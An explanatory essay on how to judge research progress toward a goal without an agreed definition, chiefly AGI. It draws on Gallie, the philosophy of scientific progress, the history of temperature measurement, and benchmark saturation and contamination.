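# Judging research progress toward a goal that has no agreed definition

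## What does it mean for a research goal to have no agreed definition?

Some research fields pursue a goal without agreeing on what reaching it would mean. The best-known current case is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the breadth of human ability. In September 2026, Greg Brockman, president of the AI company OpenAI, presented a new model with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Neither named a definition, a test or a threshold (AGI Society, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*), and specialists disputed OpenAI's claim (Information Age, 2026, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*).

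A contested goal is a research goal for which researchers disagree about what would count as reaching it. This disagreement makes it hard to tell whether the field is advancing, because researchers can't measure their distance from an endpoint they haven't agreed on. The problem affects AGI researchers, AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and cognitive scientists looking for a general theory of the mind. Fusion researchers are better off because they share a physical scale, though they still disagree about which point on it should count as success.

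### Vague, rival and open goals

People say that a goal "has no agreed definition" in at least three quite different situations.

A vague goal has clear cases and borderline ones. If the goal is to get people with spinal injuries to walk again, a patient who climbs stairs counts and one who cannot stand does not, but a patient who takes three steps with a frame and a physiotherapist is hard to classify. Researchers can set a cut-off by convention, such as ten metres without help, and little depends on whether they choose ten or twelve. Brockman spoke of AGI as if it were this sort of goal when he called it a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the press briefing (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

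Other goals have several exact definitions that describe different things. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) gives fairness as an example of a topic with incompatible mathematical definitions. A program can be fair by one definition and unfair by another. Suppose a bank uses a program to flag loan applicants who are likely to default. In one group of 100 applicants, 50 will default, and in another group of 100, 20 will. The program catches 80 percent of the defaulters in each group (40 people and 16), and 80 percent of the people it flags in each group would default. It therefore flags 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second, of whom 10 and 4 would have repaid. Since 50 people in the first group and 80 in the second would have repaid, a good borrower runs a 20 percent risk of a wrong flag in the first group and a 5 percent risk in the second.

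The bank could set that risk at 20 percent for both groups. Wrong flags in the second group would then rise from 4 to 16, and only half the flags in that group would be correct. Someone who defines fairness as equally reliable flags will approve of the first program, while someone who defines it as equal risk for good borrowers will approve of the second. If the default rates differ, no program that catches the same share of defaulters in both groups can satisfy both people unless it wrongly flags nobody. More precise definitions wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because both are already exact.

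AGI has competing definitions as well as an unclear boundary. Fletcher and Khan (2026) compare the companies' definitions in *Pathways to AGI*. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Google defines it as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and Microsoft describes the common view as AI that matches human performance at all tasks. The differences between "match" and "outperform", and between "most" and "all", are large, and none of the three definitions specifies whether the comparison is with the best person at the task, a random person or an average one. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) formally requires anyone claiming AGI to specify the range of tasks the claim covers, because the claim has no definite content without it.

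The definitions researchers have proposed differ even more. Google DeepMind grades systems by the depth and breadth of their performance. A group of 33 authors compares them with the psychometric profile of a well-educated adult, and the computer scientist François Chollet measures how efficiently a system picks up new skills. Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that these are three separate quantities rather than three estimates of the same one.

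With an open goal, nobody yet knows what a solution would look like, which is different from not knowing how to get one. Fermat's Last Theorem went unproved for more than 350 years, but any mathematician in that time could have explained what a proof had to establish. By contrast, people disagree about whether an explanation of why brain activity comes with conscious experience would be a mechanism, a new law of nature or a demonstration that the question rests on a mistake. The computer scientist Arseny Moskvichev put AGI in this group in 2025. "The problem is that we don't know what we want," he said in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, adding that such a goal has no roadmap and no reliable way to recognise it.

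A convention is enough to resolve vagueness, but not rivalry, because the rivals disagree about which convention to adopt. An open goal has to wait for more research. Observers can keep all the rival definitions in view. *From Scientific Controversies to Structured Understandings* (2026) suggests a format for this, with an "essence" of features that everyone accepts as necessary and a "definitional space" of alternatives on which there is no consensus. A goal's admissible definitions are the rival definitions that informed people seriously defend. Deciding which ones qualify takes some judgement. Fletcher and Khan note, for instance, that AI companies' definitions tend to become entangled with the strengths of their own products.

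### Gallie's essentially contested concepts

The philosopher W. B. Gallie thought that competent people would never settle on one definition for some concepts. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, compared two disagreements about a picture. People may disagree about whether it is an oil painting or a tempera painting while agreeing on what those words mean. If they disagree about whether it is a work of art, they may well be disagreeing about the proper use of "work of art". Gallie held that disputes of the second kind, about art, democracy or social justice, are genuine. No argument resolves them, but people support their positions with respectable arguments and evidence.

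He set out seven conditions for a concept of this kind:

1. It is appraisive: to apply it is to credit someone with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts, though people value it as a whole.
3. People can rank those parts differently. With democracy, one person puts first the majority's power to choose and remove governments, another every citizen's equal chance of reaching political office, another continuous participation in political life.
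4. Changing circumstances can alter what counts as the achievement, in ways that nobody can predict. Gallie's word for this is "open", in a different sense from an open goal.
5. Each party knows that others contest its use and has some appreciation of their criteria.
6. All parties trace their use to an original exemplar whose authority they acknowledge, as many political movements have looked back to the French Revolution.
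7. It is plausible that the competition between them sustains or develops what the exemplar achieved.

Gallie admitted that the last two are needed to distinguish an essentially contested concept from a "radically confused" one, where people disagree because they use one word for two different ideas.

His example is an imaginary championship in a game like skittles, with no points, judges or end of season. The champions are whichever team plays best. One team relies on speed, another on direction, and others on swerve or spin, and each team's supporters call it the true champions. All the teams learned the game from the same admired model, and each can point to real features of that model that it has kept. No general principle ranks speed above direction, so another good performance by the fast team cannot settle the argument.

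Gallie argued that a dispute can be both endless and rational. In his example, one team's brilliant display of speed may give a wavering supporter of another team a good reason to switch, and may show that other team's firmer supporters that their team has a challenge to answer. He contrasted this with science, where rival hypotheses also compete, but scientists have acknowledged methods for choosing between them and most theories are eventually defeated.

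AGI partly fits this account. Aguilera Briones finds "several" of Gallie's properties in the term: it is appraisive, complex and open to revision, and the rival parties know that others contest it. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) likewise calls AGI a "thick" concept, meaning one that mixes description (which tasks it covers) with evaluation (what counts as good behaviour in a machine). People have long revised what the goal includes. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* recounts that in 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would grease a car and play office politics. As machines kept struggling to handle objects, common definitions dropped physical work, and AGI came to mean cognitive tasks and then whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

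The shared exemplar is harder to find, and Aguilera Briones explicitly leaves that question open. The human mind is the obvious candidate, since the companies all compare their machines with people. But Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's "universal intelligence", a well-known research definition, measures an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, without reference to humans.

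The parties may also not really be competing. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* warns that the spread of the term creates an illusion of consensus, and people who have not noticed that they disagree are unlikely to improve one another's views. The same paper cites work on privacy, where disagreement seems more productive because it allows the concept to adapt to new technical and social conditions.

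Some critics would say that the concept of AGI is confused. *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025) discusses the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who likens general intelligence to phlogiston, the substance that early chemists invoked to explain burning. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American in 2024 that there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural, because cognitive abilities can trade off against each other, as in young children, who learn quickly and flexibly but plan poorly for the long term. This is a serious objection to any definition that presupposes a single general faculty, but a much weaker one to definitions that count tasks or jobs, which don't presuppose one.

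The partial fit supports Aguilera Briones's limited prediction that more evidence about what AI systems can do will not by itself close the dispute. This doesn't make every verdict equally good, because once someone fixes a definition of AGI, whether a given system meets it can be a factual question, which is rarely so with art. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, Aguilera Briones tested the claim that generative AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance and failed under three other families of definition. Under economic definitions it remained undecided, for lack of evidence on how far AI could replace workers. A single author chose and scored the definitions, so the exact tally matters less than the finding that the same evidence led to different answers.

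### Progress and arrival

Claims about a field's progress vary in strength, and some require more knowledge than others. The research on walking after spinal injury is again an example.

| Claim | What an observer has to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | How much work people are doing | Funders pay for more trials |
| Change | How the field differs from before | Laboratories switch from drugs to implants |
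| Progress since a starting point | A baseline, and a respect in which later is better | Patients who could not stand now stand in a brace |
| Progress toward an end point | The end point, and some way to judge the remaining distance | Patients walk two metres unaided, then five |
| Arrival | The end point, and a rule for when someone has reached it | Patients walk ten metres unaided |

Progress since a starting point does not guarantee progress toward the goal. A brace that holds patients upright is a real gain for them, but it is not progress toward walking if no later version could ever let them walk. This distinction matters in practice because someone can establish progress since a starting point without defining the goal. Establishing progress toward the goal seems to require a definition, although philosophical theories of progress differ on this.

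Many disputes about AGI are only about whether it has arrived. In 2023 Microsoft researchers said that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, showed "sparks" of AGI. According to Aguilera Briones, the two sides largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether that counted as general intelligence. A sceptic could accept that GPT-4 was far more able than earlier models and still deny that it was AGI. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes a commentary in *Nature* in which four academics argue that, by reasonable standards, generally intelligent machines already exist. Someone could likewise reject that conclusion and still accept that AI has advanced.

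Other disputes are about progress itself. OpenAI's o3 model did far better than its predecessors on ARC-AGI, a puzzle test that Chollet released in 2019, and some researchers called this a breakthrough. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, replied in Science News that earlier language models could already solve similar puzzles with high accuracy if someone described the pictures in words. If so, part of the apparent gain came from reading images better, and reasoning improved less than it seemed. One way to tell which kind of dispute is under way is to ask whether the objector agrees that the new system is better than the old one in the respect at issue.

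### Three accounts of progress

On the benchmark-based account, a field advances when scores on fixed, shared tests rise. A benchmark is a set of tasks scored by the same rule for every system. In ARC-AGI, for instance, the system sees a few patterns of coloured squares and has to complete a new one. People with opposite views about AGI can run the test and get the same score, even if they disagree about how much that score matters.

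On the capability-based account, a field advances when its products can do more of what people need done. Fletcher and Khan describe a measure along these lines from Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. An AI agent passes Mann's "Economic Turing Test" for a job if it does the work and the employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann would speak of "transformative AI" once agents could pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. Weighting by pay is a choice about whose needs count, and it gives unpaid work no weight.

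According to the theory-based account, a field advances when it explains and predicts more about its subject. Science News described AI models that could answer doctoral-level science questions but miscounted the r's in "strawberry". On this account, progress would mean being able to predict which questions a model will get wrong and explain why. Researchers may make a lot of progress of this kind in a year when a system gains no new abilities, and engineers may improve a system for years without being able to explain it.

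### Proxies and what happens to them

All three accounts rely on proxies, which are measurable quantities that people use in place of ones they cannot measure directly. For example, someone who wants to get fitter may count steps because a phone can count them but cannot measure fitness directly.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality that its users take it to measure. Step counts have some construct validity as a measure of fitness. They pick up walking but miss swimming, so they may be a fair guide to fitness among office workers but a bad one among members of a swimming club. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell similarly wrote in Scientific American that a machine that gets a certain score on the bar exam, which was designed for humans, cannot necessarily do what a person with that score could do.

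Now suppose an employer starts to pay a bonus for 10,000 steps a day. Some employees give up swimming to walk, and a few fake their steps by attaching their phones to a dog. Step counts rise without any gain in fitness. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people aim at it. The law concerns measures that worked tolerably well until people had a reason to push them up, whereas low construct validity can be there from the start, even when nobody is trying to cheat.

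A doctor who doubts that a step count reflects fitness can measure the patient's oxygen uptake on a treadmill. AGI has no accepted measure that could be used to check a test in this way. Amelia Hardy, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Science News that it is hard to know whether tests measure what people care about. When the goal is contested, people also care about different things, so a test's validity has to be judged separately for each admissible definition. ARC-AGI may be a good test of learning new skills, which is what Chollet means by intelligence, but a poor test of the ability to do paid work.

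## Can a field get closer to a goal that nobody can define?

Philosophers of science have argued about a similar problem since the 1960s. Most think that science advances, but they disagree about what it advances toward, and nobody has a complete true theory to measure current theories against. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002) compares progress from a starting point to a journey as far as possible from Helsinki, and progress toward an end point to a journey to San Francisco. Distance from Helsinki and distance to San Francisco are interchangeable measures only if a single road connects the two cities.

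### What each theory of progress requires

Karl Popper held that scientists aim at the truth and that most of their theories are false. If so, science can progress only if some false theories are closer to the truth than others. Examples suggest that some are. The solar system has eight planets, so someone who thinks it has nine is much less wrong than someone who thinks it has nine billion. In 1963 Popper proposed a general definition. One theory is closer to the truth than another if it has all the other's true consequences and more, with no new false ones, or if it lacks some of the other's false consequences but has all its true ones.

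Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved in 1974 that by this definition no false theory is closer to the truth than another. If the truth that Saturn has rings is added to the theory that there are nine planets, the larger theory implies a new falsehood, "there are nine planets and Saturn has rings". Removing an error doesn't bring a theory closer to the truth either. If an astronomer who believes that there are nine planets and that Mars has no moons gives up the belief about Mars, the theory loses a false consequence, but it also loses a true one, "if there are nine planets, Mars has no moons". That statement is true in standard logic because its first half is false.

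Later philosophers, among them Ilkka Niiniluoto, measured distance directly. They list the possible answers to a question, say how far apart any two of them are, and score a theory by how far the possibilities it allows lie from the true one. Since nobody knows the true one, Niiniluoto separates real progress from estimated progress. To estimate how close a theory *T* is to the truth, a scientist works out how close it would be if each possible answer *C* were true, and weights the result by the probability of that answer given the evidence *E*:

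expected closeness of *T* = Σ P(*C* | *E*) × closeness(*T*, *C*)

Suppose an astronomer thinks there is a 60 percent chance of eight planets and a 40 percent chance of nine. The guess "ten" has an expected error of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 planets, and the guess "nine" has an expected error of 0.6 planets. So moving from ten to nine looks like progress even to an astronomer who doesn't know the answer.

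This method handles ignorance of the goal better than disagreement about it. It requires a list of candidate answers, which people may not have for an open goal such as explaining consciousness. Rival definitions provide that list, but the probabilities assigned to them lose their usual meaning if none of the definitions is the right one. The astronomer's 60 percent is an estimate of how likely a factual claim is to be true. There may be no fact about which exact definition of fairness is right, and in that case a 60 percent weight on one of them expresses how much somebody cares about it.

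Researchers can also learn something true and end up further from the whole truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) gives the example of people who believe there are either 7 planets or 100, learn that there are more than 7, and conclude that there are 100.

Bird (2007) argued in *What is Scientific Progress?* that progress is simply the accumulation of scientific knowledge. Knowledge has to be true and justified, so a lucky guess doesn't count. The physicist René Blondlot believed in "N-rays" because of unreliable observations, and Bird holds that Blondlot's "discovery" would not have been progress even if the rays had turned out to exist. To judge progress this way, an observer has to recognise new knowledge but doesn't need to define an end point.

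But a lot of knowledge is trivial. In *Scientific Progress*, the philosopher Finnur Dellsén mentions a correlation between births outside Berlin's hospitals and the number of storks around the city. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Dellsén proposed that science progresses when scientists grasp how to correctly explain or predict more aspects of the world. On this view, someone who can forecast storms from a barometer has some understanding of the weather, even if they can't explain it. Einstein's 1905 explanation of Brownian motion, the jitter of tiny particles in a liquid, also counts, although it relied on a theory of heat that was still speculative. The theory-based account of progress is closest to this view. It doesn't need an end point, but it does need agreement about the subject. Two people who mean different things by "intelligence" may disagree about whether a successful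 prediction concerned intelligence.

In *The Philosophy of Progress*, Larry Laudan (1981) rejected truth as a goal for science, arguing that it is irrational to adopt a goal that we do not know how to achieve, could not recognise if we had achieved it, and cannot tell whether we are approaching. He proposed counting solved problems instead. A theory solves a problem if, together with the starting conditions, it implies a description of what puzzled people. Researchers can check this without knowing whether the theory is true. They then weight the problems by importance and subtract the ones that the theory leaves open or creates.

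This makes progress easy to recognise, perhaps too easy. In the fourteenth century, Nicole Oresme believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds. A false theory of how it does so would raise Laudan's score. *Some Problems About Solving Problems* contains the obvious objection that Oresme only thought he had a problem, because there was no fact to explain. Dellsén points out that researchers can also raise the score by deciding that an unsolved problem was never a real one. Both objections apply to contested goals, since each camp can list problems that its own methods happen to solve. Practical versions of the account are less vulnerable to this. The philosopher Heather Douglas, for instance, defines progress as a growing capacity to predict, control and intervene, which resembles the capability-based account.

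Laudan's rule about rational goals also seems too strict. *Critical Comments on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Aims* observes that people often pursue goals they don't yet understand clearly. A novelist who sets out to write a good book cannot specify it beforehand, but may still be able to tell that the third draft is better than the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a goal is worth keeping if there are reasonable indicators of progress toward it.

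Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* describes scientific progress without a goal, comparing it with evolution by natural selection, which produced the eye and the hand without aiming at them. Scientists replace one paradigm (a shared framework of theories, methods and model solutions) with another if the new one solves a recognised problem that nothing else can and promises to keep most of the old one's successes. To judge progress, an observer therefore needs only a record of what the field could do before. Kuhn admitted that this record is not neutral, because the winners of a scientific revolution write the textbooks and are unlikely to describe their victory as a step back. His account also relies on a community with shared standards, which fields that do not yet have a paradigm lack. Even where the account applies, it can show only that a field has progressed since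 some starting point.

### Miller's weather example

Agreement on the goal may not be enough either, as Miller showed with a toy example about the weather. Suppose it is actually hot, rainy and windy. Theory A is that it is cold, rainy and windy, which is wrong on one point. Theory B is that it is cold, dry and still, which is wrong on all three. A seems clearly closer to the truth.

Other people could describe the weather with the words "hot", "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan". Weather is "Minnesotan" if it is hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is hot and windy or cold and still. These three words can describe every kind of weather that "hot", "rainy" and "windy" can.

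| | In the usual words | Errors | In the new words | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Hot, rainy, windy | 0 | Hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 0 |
| Theory A | Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | Cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Theory B | Cold, dry, still | 3 | Cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

The ranking has reversed, although the weather is the same. Theory A is right about the rain but wrong about the heat, so it is also wrong about the connection between them, which is what "Minnesotan" describes. Theory B is wrong about both the rain and the heat in a way that makes it right about the connection. Both groups would recognise the truth if they had it, and they disagree only about how far each theory is from it.

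Logic alone gives no reason to prefer either vocabulary. The new words can be defined as combinations of the old ones, but the definitions also work in the other direction. It is rainy if and only if "hot" and "Minnesotan" are both true or both false, so someone who grew up with "Minnesotan" could call "rainy" the artificial word.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses two replies that have not been ruled out. The realist reply is that some words pick out real divisions in nature, and that "rainy" is a better candidate than "Minnesotan". This is plausible, but an observer then has to find out which words those are before estimating any distance. Evidence can help, for example if rain has effects of its own and Minnesotan weather has none. Tichý's reply is that the two vocabularies don't describe the same possibilities, because a possibility's position among the others is part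 of what it is. Theory A is one change away from the truth in the usual vocabulary, while the corresponding theory in the other vocabulary is at the opposite corner, so they are different theories. This removes the contradiction but creates a serious problem. Physicists can build classical mechanics from mass and position or from mass and momentum, and they normally treat the results as two versions of one theory, which is doubtful on Tichý's view.

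A more modest reply is to translate theories into a common vocabulary and compare them only as answers to the same question, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends for rival scientific theories. The question often determines which words matter. A farmer deciding whether to irrigate needs to know about rain, so for that purpose theory A is right and theory B is wrong, whichever words people use to describe the weather.

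An admissible definition of a contested goal is useful for judging progress only if it comes with a way of measuring what is missing. Two people might agree exactly on what a finished AGI would do and still disagree about whether a system that lacks one broad ability is closer to it than one that lacks three narrow ones.

### How scientists measured temperature before they could define it

Physicists developed thermometers long before they had a satisfactory definition of temperature. This history, which the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang recounts in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), is probably the best evidence that a field can improve its measurements of something it cannot yet define.

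In the early seventeenth century people had thermoscopes, glass tubes without numbered scales in which air or liquid moved as the temperature changed. They came to trust these instruments because they mostly agreed with the sense of touch, and then used them to correct it. For example, lukewarm water feels cooler to a hand that has just been in hot water than to one that has been in cold, but a thermoscope shows that the water is at one temperature.

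To put numbers on temperature, experimenters needed fixed points, meaning events that always happen at the same temperature. They tried the melting of butter and the air in deep cellars before settling on freezing and boiling water. But the temperature of boiling water varied with the air pressure and the vessel, and steam was steadier.

Measuring temperatures between the fixed points was harder. A mercury thermometer with a hundred equal divisions between freezing and boiling gives the right temperature only if mercury expands evenly. To check that, an experimenter has to compare the mercury's volume with the temperature, which requires a thermometer that is already reliable. In a bath where a mercury thermometer read 50 degrees, one filled with alcohol read about 44 and one filled with water about 26, although all three agreed at 0 and 100.

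In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault made progress without assuming that any kind of thermometer was right. He relied on a much weaker principle, that a body has only one temperature at a time. If two thermometers of the same kind give different readings in the same bath, they cannot both be correct, and that kind of thermometer is unreliable. Chang calls this the test of comparability. Mercury thermometers failed it at high temperatures, where different sorts of glass expanded differently and the readings differed by several degrees. Air thermometers did much better, even when Regnault filled them with air at different densities, and he adopted them as his standard.

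Comparability can rule out bad thermometers, but it cannot prove that one is accurate, since a whole family of instruments might agree and be wrong together. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, instead used the theory of heat engines to define an absolute temperature that does not depend on any particular substance. He and James Joule then measured how far real gases depart from ideal ones and used the results to correct the gas thermometer. Their experiments relied on ordinary thermometers, so the old instruments helped physicists develop the theory later used to correct them.

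Chang calls this process "epistemic iteration". Researchers start from a standard they know is imperfect, use it to learn more, and use what they learn to correct or replace it. Mathematicians can find the square root of 2 in a similar way. They start with a guess of 1, average it with 2 divided by the guess, and repeat, which gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142. Chang notes a limit to the comparison. Anyone can check a square root by squaring it, but scientists had no independent way to look up the true temperature, so they had to judge each round by whether their measurements became more consistent, more precise and more useful in explaining other things.

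Temperature was also an easier case than most contested goals. Mercury and alcohol thermometers gave different values for how much hotter one bath was than another, but they put the baths in the same order, so people could rank temperatures with confidence while still arguing about the scale. Two rival definitions of AGI, however, may rank the same pair of systems in opposite orders. Regnault's test still partly applies. If two teams independently build tests for the same definition and get different rankings of the same systems, at least one of the tests is a poor measure of it.

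### The agreement rule

An observer can judge some steps without choosing between rival definitions of the goal. Under the agreement rule, a step is progress if it brings the field nearer to the goal on every admissible definition, and a setback if it takes the field further away on every one. If the definitions disagree, the rule does not classify the step.

Suppose some doctors define success after spinal injury as walking ten metres with a frame, and others define it as walking ten metres without support. Four imaginary treatments have the following average results.

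| Treatment | Metres with a frame | Metres without support |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rehabilitation | 4 | 1 |
| Implant | 7 | 3 |
| Drug | 9 | 2 |
| Improved implant | 8 | 4 |

All the doctors can agree that the implant and the drug are both progress over standard rehabilitation. They cannot rank the implant against the drug, because the drug is better with a frame and the implant is better without one. Mathematicians call this a partial ordering, in which only some pairs can be ranked.

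Being unable to rank two treatments doesn't mean they are equally good. Neither the original implant nor the improved one can be ranked against the drug. If that meant both were exactly as good as the drug, they would also be as good as each other, but the improved implant is better on both measures.

Once patients can walk ten metres with a frame, no further treatment can bring them nearer to that goal, so under the strict rule nothing more would count as progress. A more sensible rule would count a step as progress if it moves closer to the goal under at least one definition and no further away under the others. Economists use the same condition when they call a change that helps someone and harms nobody a Pareto improvement.

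The more definitions an observer accepts, the fewer pairs they can rank, because all the definitions have to agree. If the definitions were unrelated and there were no ties, two of them would agree about half of all pairs, five about one pair in 16, and ten about one in 512 (for *n* definitions, the share is 1 in 2 to the power *n* − 1). Real definitions usually overlap, so they agree more often than this. The same problem arises in the philosophy of science. The philosopher Isaac Levi wanted scientific hypotheses to be both informative and probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most hypotheses would be incomparable if one had to beat another on both counts to be better. Levi combined the two into a weighted score, which ranks every hypothesis. The weight reflects how much risk of error a scientist will accept, so a more cautious scientist may rank the hypotheses differently.

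It also matters which definitions are on the list, because a single eccentric one can block a verdict. Anyone who accepts the "Minnesotan" vocabulary alongside the usual one can no longer call theory A closer to the truth than theory B. To be admitted, a definition needs serious defenders, which should keep out most eccentric ones. But a company or critic that dislikes a verdict has a reason to defend an extra definition.

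The definitions may agree more often on what counts as progress when the goal is far away. In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared this to driving to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. Passengers who start far away can agree on the road even if one is going to Berkeley and another to San Jose.

Some geometry shows how strong this effect is. Suppose all the passengers' destinations lie in a circle with a radius of 50 kilometres. At 600 kilometres from the centre, the circle spans about 5 degrees on either side of the centre (the angle whose sine is 50/600). At 60 kilometres, it spans about 56 degrees on either side.

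A short drive brings the car nearer to a town if the road points less than 90 degrees away from it. When the car is 600 kilometres from the centre of the circle, any road within 85 degrees of the direction to the centre brings it nearer to every town in the circle. At 60 kilometres, the road must be within 34 degrees. Roads that lead toward some of the towns and away from others make up about 5 percent of all directions at 600 kilometres and 63 percent at 60 kilometres. Inside the circle, every road leads away from at least one town.

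People who define a goal differently may have good reason to agree about progress for a long time and then start to disagree as they approach it. This holds only if their definitions are close together relative to their distance from the goal. If one traveler wants to go to San Francisco and another to Seattle, they may have to part much earlier than two travelers going to different parts of the same city. Disagreement alone therefore doesn't show that the goal is near, since the definitions may have been far apart from the start.

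### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

Even unanimous agreement that a field is nearer its goal can mislead. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI research from the 1960s on, compared claims of progress in AI to believing that someone climbing a tree is making progress toward the moon. With the moon overhead, a climber ten metres up is nearer to every possible landing site, so the agreement rule counts the climb as progress. But the climber has covered only about one part in 38 million of the distance and can't reach the moon by climbing to the top of the tree.

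In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), Dreyfus took the term "first step fallacy" from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to call an early success a first step toward a goal, which already assumes that later steps of the same kind lead there. Dreyfus added that if human-like AI is impossible, talk of incremental progress toward it makes no sense.

Melanie Mitchell restated the objection in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). The first of the four fallacies about AI she listed is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. People had described the chess computer Deep Blue and later systems as steps toward general AI. Mitchell argued that common sense had always been the unexpected obstacle on this supposed continuum, and a better chess program is no closer to having it.

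The objection is right that getting nearer to a goal does not imply that the same method will reach it. But this supports less than critics sometimes conclude. We know that tree-climbing is a dead end because we know how high trees grow and how rockets work. Someone who knew neither could not tell a dead end from a first step, and would have no better grounds for denying progress than for asserting it. To use the comparison against a particular research programme, a critic has to identify a limit like the treetop. Mitchell did so when she named common sense, and people can test whether newer systems get past that obstacle. Her point about narrowness also applies less directly to language models that handle many kinds of tasks than it did to Deep Blue.

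A climb can also be useful in another way. In 1648 Florin Périer carried a mercury barometer up the Puy de Dôme, a mountain in central France, and found that the mercury stood lower at the top. This was early evidence that the air thins with height, which anyone who wants to leave the atmosphere needs to know. His measurement was therefore relevant to reaching the moon, even though the altitude he reached was not. According to Dellsén's *Promoting Scientific Progress*, an event can promote progress, roughly by raising the amount of progress one should expect, without being progress itself.

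Getting nearer to a goal may not shorten the path that remains. The method that produced the gains may have a ceiling, as with the tree, or the best route may lead away from the goal for a while. Suppose all the bridges across San Francisco Bay are closed. A driver in Oakland is about 13 kilometres from San Francisco but has to drive well over 100 kilometres around the southern end of the bay, starting with a long stretch that leads away from the city. A driver in Palo Alto is about 50 kilometres away and has roughly that far to drive. In the extreme case, there is no route. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives walking to the moon as its example of a goal that nobody can rationally pursue.

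Distance to a goal indicates how much work remains only if states nearer to the goal also have less work left, and an observer cannot tell from the distances alone whether they do. The observer also needs to know about the routes, such as which bridges are open or how tall trees grow. Without that knowledge, an observer who applies the agreement rule can still establish that a field has moved nearer to its goal on every admissible definition, but not that it will arrive sooner.

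## What do benchmark scores show about progress?

To build a benchmark, researchers have to turn a loose idea such as "reasoning" into a number. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems from 2021, is meant to measure mathematical reasoning over several steps. It uses word problems and counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches the reference answer. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) calls these three parts the phenomenon, the task and the metric. Designers often test people as well, because a system's score of 60 percent is hard to interpret without knowing whether most people get 95 or 30. Many also withhold some items from developers so that a system cannot do well by having seen the answers.

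A fixed test lets strangers compare their systems and work on the same problem. In 2020, 913 teams entered the first formal competition on ARC-AGI, Chollet's puzzle test, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By 2026, competitions on the test's successors drew 8,466 teams, Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. Such contests also leave a public record of which methods worked. The 2020 winner solved about 20 percent of the hidden puzzles with a program that tried out combinations of hand-written operations, and most entrants used this approach for the next three years. In 2024, a team reached 53.5 percent by continuing to train a model during the test.

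### From floor to saturation

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test from 2020 on subjects from history to genetics. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) follows models' scores on it from near 25 percent, the score expected from guessing, to near the ceiling. If a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. The last column of the table gives estimates of *k* from this formula.

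| Model | Released | MMLU score | Estimated share known |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 32.4% | 10% |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 43.9% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 86.4% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 88.7% | 85% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 90.2% | 87% |

About 6.5 percent of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 percent. GPT-4 scored 42.5 points higher than GPT-3, while GPT-4.1 scored only 3.8 points higher than GPT-4. The gains shrank because the test had saturated, so they aren't evidence that AI progress nearly stopped in 2023. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88 and 93 percent, and differences that small could be noise.

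A test that is too hard also hides progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. Scores that stay at the top or bottom of a test's scale are therefore poor evidence that a field has stalled.

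When a test saturates, researchers usually write a harder one. MMLU's lead author helped create Humanity's Last Exam, on which the top score was 13.4 percent when the exam was released in early 2025 and 44.7 percent by April 2026. But scores on the two tests are not on the same scale, so researchers can't use them to measure progress from one test to the next.

### Contamination

Scores can also rise because a model's training data contains test items or close variants of them. Researchers call this contamination. Keeping test items private prevents the simplest kind, in which a model has memorised the answers, but is less effective if developers train on large numbers of similar items.

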